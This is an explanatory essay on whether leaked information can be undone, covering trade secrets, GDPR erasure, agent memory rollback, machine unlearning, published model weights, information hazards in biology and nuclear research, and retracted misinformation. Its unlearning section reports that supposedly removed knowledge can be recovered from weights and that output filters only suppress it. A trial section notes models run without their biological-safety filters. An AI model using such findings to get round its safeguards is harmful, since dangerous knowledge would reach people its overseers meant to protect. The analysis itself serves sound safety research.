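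Courts struggle to undo a leak even when the secret has reached only one competitor. In *Waymo v. Uber*, Waymo, a maker of self-driving cars, accused Uber of benefiting from design files that a departing engineer had taken. Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026), a commentary by two practitioners at the law firm Venable, says that the court focused on whether the designs had already entered Uber's engineering work. An idea that has influenced many small decisions is very hard to remove, and the court treated this as irreparable harm. Uber settled in 2018 with shares worth about 245 million dollars, which compensated Waymo but did not remove whatever Uber's engineers may have learned.

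The two practitioners say an AI system can spread a trade secret in a similar way, because it may keep prompts, logs and summaries and use them in later work. They say this retention or reuse can end secrecy even if nobody trains a model on the material. This seems too strong as a general rule, since a company can normally share a secret with a supplier who has promised to protect it. Their own advice, to buy business licences that restrict what the provider may keep, relies on such promises. The warning fits better where an employee pastes source code into a public chatbot. In a survey the practitioners cite, roughly four in ten employees admitted to putting sensitive workplace information into AI tools without permission.

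American law is more generous about documents sent by mistake during a lawsuit. A client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer are normally privileged, which means that the other side can't demand them or use them as evidence. Handing one over can forfeit, or waive, the privilege. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), a disclosure in a federal proceeding, or to a federal office or agency, does not waive it if three things hold:

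1. The disclosure was inadvertent.
2. The holder had taken reasonable steps to prevent it.
3. The holder promptly took reasonable steps to put it right.

Under a companion rule of civil procedure, 26(b)(5)(B), the recipient must promptly return, sequester or destroy the document and any copies once the holder gives notice. She may not use or disclose it until the court has settled the claim. If she has already passed it on, she must take reasonable steps to get it back.

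This restores the client's legal position by keeping the document out of evidence, as if nobody had sent it. But the opposing lawyer may still remember that the client called his own case weak, and she may bargain harder without quoting him. In serious cases a court can deal with her knowledge by disqualifying her from the case. Rule 502(b) would not help a firm whose agent posted a lawyer's letter in a public repository, because that disclosure was not made in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency.

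Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person require an organisation to erase data about her without undue delay, for example when it no longer needs the data or used them unlawfully. Exceptions include those for free expression, legal obligations and legal claims. If the organisation has made the data public, it must take reasonable steps, given the cost and available technology, to tell others processing them that she wants links and copies erased. Article 19 also requires it to notify everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

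A former patient can have a clinic erase her record if no exception applies, and the clinic will usually have to pass her request on to the laboratory that received a copy. A successful request reduces the number of copies and so the chance of another leak. But it doesn't help her find a stranger who downloaded the file, and the clinic doesn't have to guarantee that everyone it notifies will comply.

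Regulators have also made organisations delete what they built from data. In *FTC v. Everalbum*, the US Federal Trade Commission required a photo company to delete improperly obtained biometric data and the AI models it had trained on them. Deleting a whole model is a blunt remedy, but it covers every copy the company holds, and nobody has to work out which part of the model came from which face.

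### What an agent remembers

Within a single conversation, a language model can be returned to an earlier state. Its reply depends on its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and on its context, which is the text in front of it at that moment. If an operator deletes the price list from the context, along with everything the model wrote after reading it, each possible next reply is as likely as if the model had never seen the list. Nobody can make the customer who read the email forget it.

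In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) build a theory of interrupting agents on this fact. They divide an agent's state into what it knows, which the operator can always cut back, and what it has changed in the world, which the operator can restore only in part. When a user changes her mind partway through a task, their method finds the earliest step that conflicts with the new instructions and can't simply be undone. It returns to the point just before that step, compensates where it can for what the agent did after that point, and continues. They tested the method with simulated tools, so no real person read any of the emails. The results were about as good as those from starting again, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps of finished work.

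Zhai and colleagues count fetching a web page as harmless, although nobody can take back a request once it reaches someone else's server. If the agent put a customer's name in the search terms, the server may have logged the name, and cutting back the agent's context doesn't delete it from the log.

Many agents also keep notes between conversations. Suppose the firm's assistant reads the price list on Monday and saves a note that the best discount is 15 per cent. On Wednesday it uses the note to write a summary of the week. On Friday it drafts a quotation from the summary, and a second agent copies the figure into a shared spreadsheet. On Saturday the owner deletes the note. The summary, the quotation and the spreadsheet still contain the discount, and the assistant will probably use it again the following Monday.

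To do better, the system needs to record the sources of every item it stores. The owner can then start from the note, find everything made from it, then everything made from those items, and so on until nothing new turns up. The owner must then decide what to do about each item. The assistant can rewrite the summary without the note, but the quotation may already be with a customer. If any step failed to record its sources, the search will miss what that step produced and everything made from it.

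Restoring the whole memory from last Sunday's backup avoids the search, but it also erases a week of unrelated notes. It may bring back a permission the owner withdrew on Tuesday or an address that a customer asked the firm to delete. The firm would need to repeat those removals after restoring the backup, so it must have kept a list of them somewhere else.

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more about storing and retrieving information than about governing it, recovering from errors or discarding information. They call rollback the rarest capability. They say their collection is not exhaustive, and because it covers research, some commercial products may do better. The rules they propose for systems whose memory changes include carrying each deletion through to anything derived from the deleted item and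 keeping a record of every item's origin.

### Removing knowledge from a trained model

If a developer has trained a model on the price list, the model has no separate record of it to delete. Training adjusts the model's weights a little for each document, and those same weights store what the model learned from all the others. Removing the influence of particular training data is called machine unlearning.

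The strictest version asks for the model that the developer would have had if the record had never been in the data. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the data, *x* the record to remove and *U* the unlearning procedure. *U* is exact if, for every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *x*) falls in *S*] = Pr[*A*(*D* without *x*) falls in *S*].

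Discarding the model and training again without *x* satisfies this, but it can be very expensive. The Venable practitioners quote estimates from Stanford's AI Index of about $78 million to train GPT-4 and $191 million to train Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Few secrets would be worth spending that much to remove.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a faster way to get an exact result, called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer splits the data into parts, called shards, trains a small model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. Within each shard, she adds the data slice by slice and saves a copy of the model before each new slice. To remove a record, she finds its shard, goes back to the copy saved before its slice was added, and retrains that model from there without the record. The other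 models weren't trained on the record, so they can stay as they are. On a set of shopping records, this was 4.63 times as fast as retraining everything. On a harder image task, with help from earlier training, it was 1.36 times as fast.

The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. With 20 shards, a single request touches one of them, or 5 per cent of the data. If *k* requests arrive together and fall on shards at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is

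20 × (1 − 0.95^*k*),

which is about 8 for ten requests and 19 for sixty. At that point the developer is retraining nearly everything. More shards would help, but each small model would then learn from less data and the votes would tend to become less accurate. The developer also has to choose this design before training starts. Developers of large language models normally train one big model on all their data, and for them SISA comes too late.

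Even exact removal covers only the records that somebody identified for removal. If a trade magazine elsewhere in the data also mentions the discount, the retrained model can learn it from there.

Approximate unlearning changes the weights of the finished model so that it stops giving the unwanted information and otherwise works as before. For some simple kinds of model, researchers can prove that the result is close to a model retrained without that information, using a bound like the one in differential privacy. Developers of large language models generally have no such proof, so they test the model with questions. These tests may not distinguish a model that has lost a fact from one that still contains it but no longer outputs it.

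The evidence suggests that knowledge often remains in a model after unlearning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested several methods on facts that models had learned in their main training. After unlearning, the models did badly on questions about those facts, but the researchers recovered 88 per cent of the earlier accuracy. Nobody could have worked out the tested facts from what the researchers gave the model, so most of the information must still have been in the weights. Newer methods may do better, though in April 2026 the Venable practitioners still described unlearning as experimental and noted that supposedly unlearned content can sometimes be partly recovered.

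Leaving material out from the start seems to last longer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and then trained models from scratch. These models resisted up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of further training on such text, more than ten times what earlier protections applied after training had withstood. They could still use the information if it was supplied in the prompt. Filtering has to happen before training, however, so it doesn't help a developer who discovers the price list in a model she has already built.

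She may settle for a filter that blocks any answer containing the discount. The practitioners correctly object that this suppresses the information without deleting it, but a filter may be enough as long as she keeps the weights private and runs the model only on her own servers. Users then see only the model's answers, and she can improve the filter whenever it misses something.

### When the weights are public

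Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory card. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own computer without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot revoke their access. If the developer hosts the model instead, she can switch it off or replace it with a corrected version overnight for every user.

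Meta quickly lost this control over its LLaMA models. In February 2023 it offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted the files for anyone to download. Meta's takedown requests removed some of the links, but people had already copied the files and kept sharing them, so the application process no longer limited who could get the weights.

A developer who later finds personal records in a published model can take down the original, publish a cleaned version and change the licence. This protects people who download the model from then on, and a law-abiding company may well switch to the cleaned version. It does not change copies on other people's disks or the many variants that users make by training a model further and sharing the result. The developer also cannot add an output filter to a copy on someone else's machine, because the holder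 decides what software runs there. If approximate unlearning had only hidden some knowledge in the model, anyone with the file would still have that knowledge and could examine the file for as long as they liked.

Published models go out of date, and most users move to better ones within a year or two. This reduces the harm from an old model's capabilities, because newer models usually have them too. It doesn't help a person whose address the old model memorised, because somebody looking for that address has no reason to upgrade.

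## Is dangerous research knowledge permanent once it is published?

Published AI models go out of date, but a correct finding about how a virus spreads or how a bomb works stays correct, and nobody can replace it the way a developer can replace a leaked key. How dangerous the finding remains depends on whether anyone develops a defence and on what else a reader needs to use it.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogued the ways true statements can do harm. He defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread. He did not cover false information or try to weigh the harms against the benefits of open research.

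Several of Bostrom's categories apply to research papers. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ or the blueprint of a weapon. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. His example is using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be enough for a well-prepared team to work out the rest. Merely demonstrating that something is possible can also make others more likely to try it and succeed. An *attention hazard* can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and an expert who points out the most harmful ones saves them much of the search.

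Withdrawing a dangerous paper draws attention to it. If a journal pulls a paper on security grounds, readers learn which paper to look for, and anyone who saved a copy learns that it is worth keeping. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir, which he calls rather dull but which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### Three attempts to hold something back

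In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports 577 confirmed cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. Some virologists thought the true death rate was much lower, because mild cases went uncounted. Fouchier called the altered virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, and newspapers reported the story. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had meanwhile reached a similar result.

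Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for an opinion, though the board had no power to forbid publication. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* records that in December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan under which certain authorised researchers would still have received the omitted details. The board was trying to contain a data hazard after the idea was already public. Anyone who followed the news knew which virus it was, that somebody had made it spread between mammals, and that the US government found the method worrying.

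In March 2012 the board reversed its decision, voting unanimously for full publication of a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The board now thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the findings might help health officials spot dangerous strains in birds. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. The board could reverse itself only because it had first decided to withhold. If it had approved publication in December and grown worried in March, a second vote would have achieved very little.

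The later American rules tried to settle the question before there were any results to leak. From 2013, the health department reviewed certain H5N1 experiments before funding them. According to Epstein, one condition was that researchers should expect to share their findings widely. A proposal whose results looked too dangerous to share would therefore not be funded. The rule covered only research that the department funded, so a private laboratory could still run such experiments.

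In October 2013 researchers at California's public health department reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a sick infant. As far as they knew, no existing antitoxin worked against it. They published their reports in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* but, unusually, withheld the toxin's genetic sequence. Over the next two years other laboratories found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin, and researchers made the sequence public. The delay seems to have done fairly little harm, although it slowed outside scientists who wanted to check whether the toxin was really new.

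In 1979 the American government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the account together himself without access to secrets. In March a federal judge ordered the magazine not to publish it. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur that contained similar information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November.

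The lawsuit probably spread the information further than the magazine would have alone. MacKenzie says in *Knowing Machines* that the lawsuit drew attention to Morland's article and in effect officially confirmed some of his guesses, which readers had been unable to check. It also made collecting such information a cause for campaigners. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union searched the public shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and found a detailed technical report that officials had declassified by mistake.

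### Findings that somebody can patch

Everyone can now read the botulinum sequence, but doctors have an antitoxin, which reduces the danger in roughly the way that replacing a leaked key does. Computer security routinely relies on this kind of neutralising. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and waits, often 90 days, before publishing. The maker uses the time to write a patch, a small update that removes the flaw. Once a computer's owner has installed the patch, a published description of the flaw is no use against that machine. Publication even helps once a patch is available, because it gives owners a reason to install it.

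The method works less well on machines that nobody updates. Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, the malicious program WannaCry used the same flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals, mostly because their owners had not installed the patch. A patch can also create an attention hazard, since an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what the maker changed.

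Biology has no equivalent to the routine patching of software. A vaccine against a new strain of flu takes months at best, and health services then have to give it to people one at a time across the world. Nobody can change the physics of a hydrogen bomb, so governments have relied on controlling the other things a bomb-maker needs, above all plutonium and enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. A reader who has the published design but not the material can't do much with it, and may also lack the skill to build a bomb.

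### Skills that readers have to learn for themselves

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nobody can build a nuclear weapon from documents alone. It distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has fully put into words and perhaps nobody can. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, because people who ride well can't say how they do it and children learn by practice.

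The explicit knowledge in thousands of libraries will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. Tacit knowledge can disappear, because skills fade without practice and die with the people who have them unless they train successors. If every country stopped designing nuclear weapons for two generations, engineers who wanted to start again would have the old diagrams and textbooks but would have to rediscover much of the craft by trial and error. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that, in this qualified sense, the world would have uninvented the bomb.

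Their evidence, also set out in a chapter of MacKenzie's book, begins with the wartime Los Alamos laboratory. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join it, arguing that assembling a bomb would be easy once somebody had made the plutonium. An early plan was for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some were there because managers had decided to purify plutonium on site, but many were working on engineering problems that the physicists had badly underestimated.

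MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said that even their best computer models were approximations, and that they relied on judgement acquired by working beside experienced designers and watching tests. Designers who wanted to keep testing had a motive for saying this, but the minority who favoured a test ban did not deny it. Nor did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* puts the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen.

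The last evidence is the record of countries that tried to copy or repeat the American work. The dates below come from MacKenzie's chronology.

| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | Years taken | Further years to a hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 |
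| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 3 |

The Soviet team set out to copy the American bomb using a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs. The British team wanted to copy the same bomb and included people who had helped design it. Both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. American officials have said that China later gave Pakistan a complete, tested design, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master part of it.

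These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Every country in the table had to produce its own plutonium or uranium, which took far more money and labour than the design did, and nobody knows how quickly the designers would have finished if they had had the material from the start. The last column of the table supports the opposite conclusion, since three of the four later countries moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge both points. They also concede that people who start again will know that a bomb can be built, which the first builders did not. The civilian nuclear industry teaches some of the same skills, they add, and machines now on sale can do jobs that used to need skilled workers. Nor could they rule out that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

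I would not call this a case for the reversibility of publication, though it is a good case against equating publication with capability.

MacKenzie himself describes much of the explicit knowledge as irrevocably in the public domain. The tacit skills fade only if everybody who has them stops practising for decades, and a scientist who regrets a paper can't make that happen. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of a much larger dismantling that also includes a country's materials and institutions.

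### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The argument from skill would be much weaker if software could teach the skill. Language models answer written questions about laboratory work very well, and on some tests they beat experts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models help beginners do the work itself. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody told them which methods or materials to use.

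The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Four people in the first group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the second (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the results are compatible with the models having cut the success rate to a quarter or more than doubled it.

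Other measures somewhat favoured the model users. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also designed an analysis that combined all the tasks. It suggested that a model user was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Model users also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

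The internet-only group is a fair test of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. Its members could read almost everything published on these tasks, and 71 of the 76 still failed to complete the core sequence. But more than half of them learned to grow cells without a teacher, even though experts had expected that task to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A video can evidently show some of what a written method leaves out, so part of the skill that was tacit in 1995 may now be public.

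The trial has several limits, most of which Hong and colleagues describe themselves:

- They had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.
- Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder.
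- They had only four hours of training in how to use the models, and many never uploaded a picture of their work. More practised users might have got more help.
- The models date from mid-2025. GPT-5 arrived only in August, when the trial was more than half over.

Developers describe their newer models as more capable. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its statement about uplift concerns groups with money and probably trained staff. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models.

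If later models teach laboratory skills well, papers that are already public will become more dangerous. An editor who decides today that a method is safe to print because few people could carry it out is also guessing about future readers and the tools they will have.

### Why one publisher is enough

Often several groups have the same finding, and any one of them can publish it. Suppose that 20 groups do, that publication would do more harm than good, and that each group independently has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging this and publishing. The chance that at least one does so is

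1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or about 64 per cent. To bring it down to 5 per cent, each group would have to misjudge no more than about once in 390 times. As with the 200 holders of the price list, the result depends on independence: if all the groups rely on the same adviser and make the same mistakes, the chance of publication stays at 5 per cent.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name. In the paper's model, each group estimates the value of publishing with some random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single group then has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking that publication would do good, and with four groups the chance that at least one thinks so is about 50 per cent. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, even though nobody in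 the model is selfish and the estimates are right on average.

One of their examples is the magazine *The Progressive*. They say probably only four governments knew the secret of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and each had chosen to keep it, though MacKenzie's chronology shows that five countries had tested one by then. The magazine's staff thought the public debate was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb, and their decision alone was enough to make the secret public.

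Bostrom and colleagues propose that a group in this position should be more reluctant to act than its own estimate suggests. In one version of the model, a group should publish only if it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54 when two groups have the finding, or more than 1 when four do. It could also consult the others and follow the majority. Consulting them can be hard when the research is dangerous, because a group may not know who else has the finding, and asking around may disclose it.

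The curse also affects reversible actions, but less severely, because another group can repair the mistake with some effort. If one of twenty groups publishes, the other nineteen can't undo it, whereas a group that has stayed silent can still publish next year if it changes its mind.

Keeping a discovery secret can also do harm, and the secret may not last because others may find the same thing. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb, and at first he decided to tell nobody. He assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments, and he was right. When war broke out he told colleagues, because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. A critic's reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act without general consent and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record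 does not clearly support their principle. This is a serious objection to a general rule against acting without consent, which would also discourage whistleblowers. The objection is weaker for pathogens, because a single mistake could kill a great many people and there are so far few past cases to learn from.

### Publishing a warning about mirror life

Scientists sometimes foresee a danger that nobody has yet created, and warning others about it also discloses it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and all known life uses the same forms for its proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists feared that immune systems might fail to recognise it and that few natural predators could eat it, so it might spread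 largely unchecked through people, animals and plants.

A group of scientists, some of whom had earlier worked towards making a living mirror bacterium, asked researchers not to try to build one and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. They thought that nobody could build one for at least a decade. Scientists and funders discussed the question at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. Participants broadly agreed that nobody should make a living mirror bacterium, but disagreed about where restrictions should begin. Mirror-image molecules can't reproduce on their own, and chemists hope to use them in medicines that last longer in the body.

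The warning created an idea hazard and an attention hazard, because it told a worldwide audience, including anyone who might want such a weapon, that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic. The case for publishing it was still fairly strong. The most likely maker of a mirror bacterium was a well-meaning laboratory that had not thought about the danger, and a private letter could not have reached every such laboratory and potential funder. Mirror bacteria were also a long way from being built, so governments had time to act. The H5N1 papers gave them no such time, because two laboratories had already made that virus. Funders can lift their restrictions within a year if later research shows that the fear was exaggerated, but if it was justified, people who want to do harm will still know about mirror bacteria, and the restrictions will have to last as long as that knowledge does.

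## How much of a message stays with people after it is withdrawn?

If the fears about mirror bacteria turn out to be exaggerated, the scientists who published the warning can retract it. A retraction might undo a reader's memory of the warning, her belief in it, and her use of it in later reasoning, but it doesn't affect all three equally.

Suppose a local newspaper reports that a restaurant gave forty people food poisoning, and the next day admits it named the wrong restaurant. A reader may stop believing the report, but she will probably remember it. Remembering it does no harm in itself, and may even help her recognise the story as withdrawn if she hears it again. But when a friend suggests the restaurant a month later, she may still prefer to go somewhere else. Psychologists call this continued influence, the effect a statement still has on people's reasoning after they learn it was false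 or withdrawn.

### The closet that turned out to be empty

The best-known experiment on continued influence is about a warehouse fire. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) gave American psychology students a series of short messages about the fire, which may have started with a short circuit in a closet. Some students read that somebody had carelessly stored flammable materials in the closet, and later that the closet had in fact been empty. A control group learned straight away that it was empty and never read about the materials.

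Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the students who had read the withdrawn message mentioned the flammable materials much more often when they explained the fire. The difference was 1.52 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average student who had read the message relied on the materials more than about 94 per cent of the control group did. The paper's five experiments were small, averaging 49 people each.

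Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, repeated the experiment online with a French translation of the story and 44 participants. They asked six questions, such as where the explosions had probably happened, and participants spread ten points across four possible answers to each. One answer to each question fitted the withdrawn message, which mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. The corrected group gave those answers an average of 21.7 points out of 60. The control group gave them 15.8, close to the 15 they would have received if participants had spread their points evenly.

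That difference is 0.69 standard deviations, which puts the average corrected reader above about 75 per cent of the control group. The margin of error is wide, from 0.08 to 1.29. The paper reports that 44 people were enough to detect a difference of 0.40 reliably, but by the standard formula, the smallest difference that two groups of this size can reliably detect is about 0.87. The replication is therefore fair evidence that the effect is real, but we can learn little from it about the size of the effect.

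Pooling many experiments gives a much smaller figure. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections do not entirely remove the effect of misinformation. The remaining effect was a correlation of 0.05, or roughly 0.1 standard deviations, and it only just reached statistical significance. With an effect of that size, the average corrected person's views would be closer to the false claim than those of about 54 per cent of people who had never met it.

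An average this small probably combines cases of strong influence with cases of none. *Did he or didn't he?* describes three experiments in which participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them dull. One said, for example, that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife, and the researchers later withdrew it for some participants. The experiments gave mixed evidence that the withdrawn claim still affected people's impressions of John.

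A retraction can also spread the claim it withdraws. Connor Desai and Reimers (2019), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, ran two experiments with the warehouse story in which the control group read only the correction. It said that a closet "reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had been empty. These participants mentioned the paint and gas as often as those who had read both the false message and the correction. One interpretation is that the correction worked perfectly, bringing the misled readers level with the control group. Connor Desai and Reimers thought that merely reading about paint and gas had given the control group the idea. The results can't show which is right, because every group in the comparison had read about paint and gas.

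### When people learn that the evidence was invented

Readers of the warehouse story had no personal stake in it. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested beliefs that people hold about themselves. Across two experiments, 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their sensitivity to other people. The researchers told them that they had done well or badly, then explained that the results had been chosen at random beforehand and did not measure anyone's ability.

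Participants understood and accepted this explanation. Yet those who had "succeeded" still rated their ability higher and expected to do better next time than those who had "failed". In the second experiment, observers who watched the test and overheard the explanation made the same mistake about the participants. Psychologists call this belief perseverance.

Researchers who deceive participants normally debrief them, which means telling them the truth at the end. Ross and colleagues found that a fuller debriefing, which also described belief perseverance and how it works, generally removed the false self-assessments. But Miketta later reported in her dissertation that debriefing failed to undo the effects of false feedback, which lasted for a day or longer. She also had participants play a virtual ball game in which simulated players left them out. Their mood was still worse several hours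 later, even though she had used the kind of debriefing that researchers considered most effective. This result is better evidence about hurt feelings than about reasoning, because a bad mood is not a false belief. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) point out that there has been little research on whether debriefing fully removes the effects of deception, although the ethics of such experiments depend on it.

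In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Anderson, Lepper and Ross measured how much of a belief remains after all the evidence for it is withdrawn. They gave Stanford students the files of two firefighters, one successful and one not, with each man's answers to a test of whether he preferred risky or cautious choices. In half the students' files the successful man preferred risk, and in the other half's he preferred caution. Some of the students then wrote an explanation of the pattern. Afterwards, the researchers told most of the students that both files were invented.

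Finally, every student estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on new questions. The table shows the estimate for good firefighters minus the estimate for bad ones, in percentage points, from the second of the paper's two experiments.

| Group | Saw files favouring risk | Saw files favouring caution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not debriefed | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
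| Debriefed, had written an explanation | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Debriefed, had not written one | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

If debriefing had worked completely, the gap would have fallen to about zero, because the two columns differed only in the files. About 45 per cent of the gap remained among students who had not written an explanation, and 84 per cent among those who had. These percentages are rough because each cell of the table contains only ten students. On one of the other two measures, writing an explanation made no clear difference.

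The students could describe the debriefing accurately, and none of them said they suspected it was untrue, but they still thought the pattern they had explained was correct. One who had seen the files favouring risk warned the researchers that their experiment would fail, because nobody could be convinced that cautious firefighters did better.

Anderson and colleagues are cautious about calling this irrational. An invented case can remind people of a good argument or of real evidence they had overlooked, and they would be right to keep those after learning the case was invented. But students who saw opposite files became confident of opposite conclusions, which cannot both be true.

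### Why withdrawn information stays in use

Suppose the stock manager at a small firm hears on Monday that a supplier is close to bankruptcy. He concludes that last week's delivery was late because the supplier couldn't pay its haulier. He also decides that a large order due in December probably won't arrive, and puts the chance of that at 60 per cent, when a week ago he would have said 10. On Thursday the accountant tells him that she had mixed up the supplier with a company with a similar name.

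A perfect reasoner would trace both conclusions back to the rumour, drop them and return to 10 per cent. The manager readily accepts that the rumour was false, but three things can now go wrong:

- **He is missing an explanation.** The delivery really was late, and without the rumour he doesn't know why. Money trouble still comes to mind, because it is the only cause he has ever considered.
- **He fails to recall the correction.** When a colleague asks in November about finding a second supplier, the word "bankruptcy" comes back to him and Thursday's conversation doesn't.
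- **His conclusions have outlived their source.** He remembers the December order as risky but not how he came to think so. The two conclusions can even support each other. If the supplier was too short of money to pay a haulier, it may well fail in December.

There is good evidence that people keep using withdrawn information when they lack another explanation. In a conference paper, Johnson and Seifert found that people kept using discredited information when it explained why something had happened, but not when the story mentioned it only in passing. Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, found that giving people a different explanation consistently reduced the misinformation's continued influence across three studies and two measures. So if the lorry had broken down, the accountant could do more good by adding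 that explanation.

Forgetting the retraction also seems to matter, but it cannot be the whole cause. According to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people often keep using withdrawn information even when they remember the retraction well.

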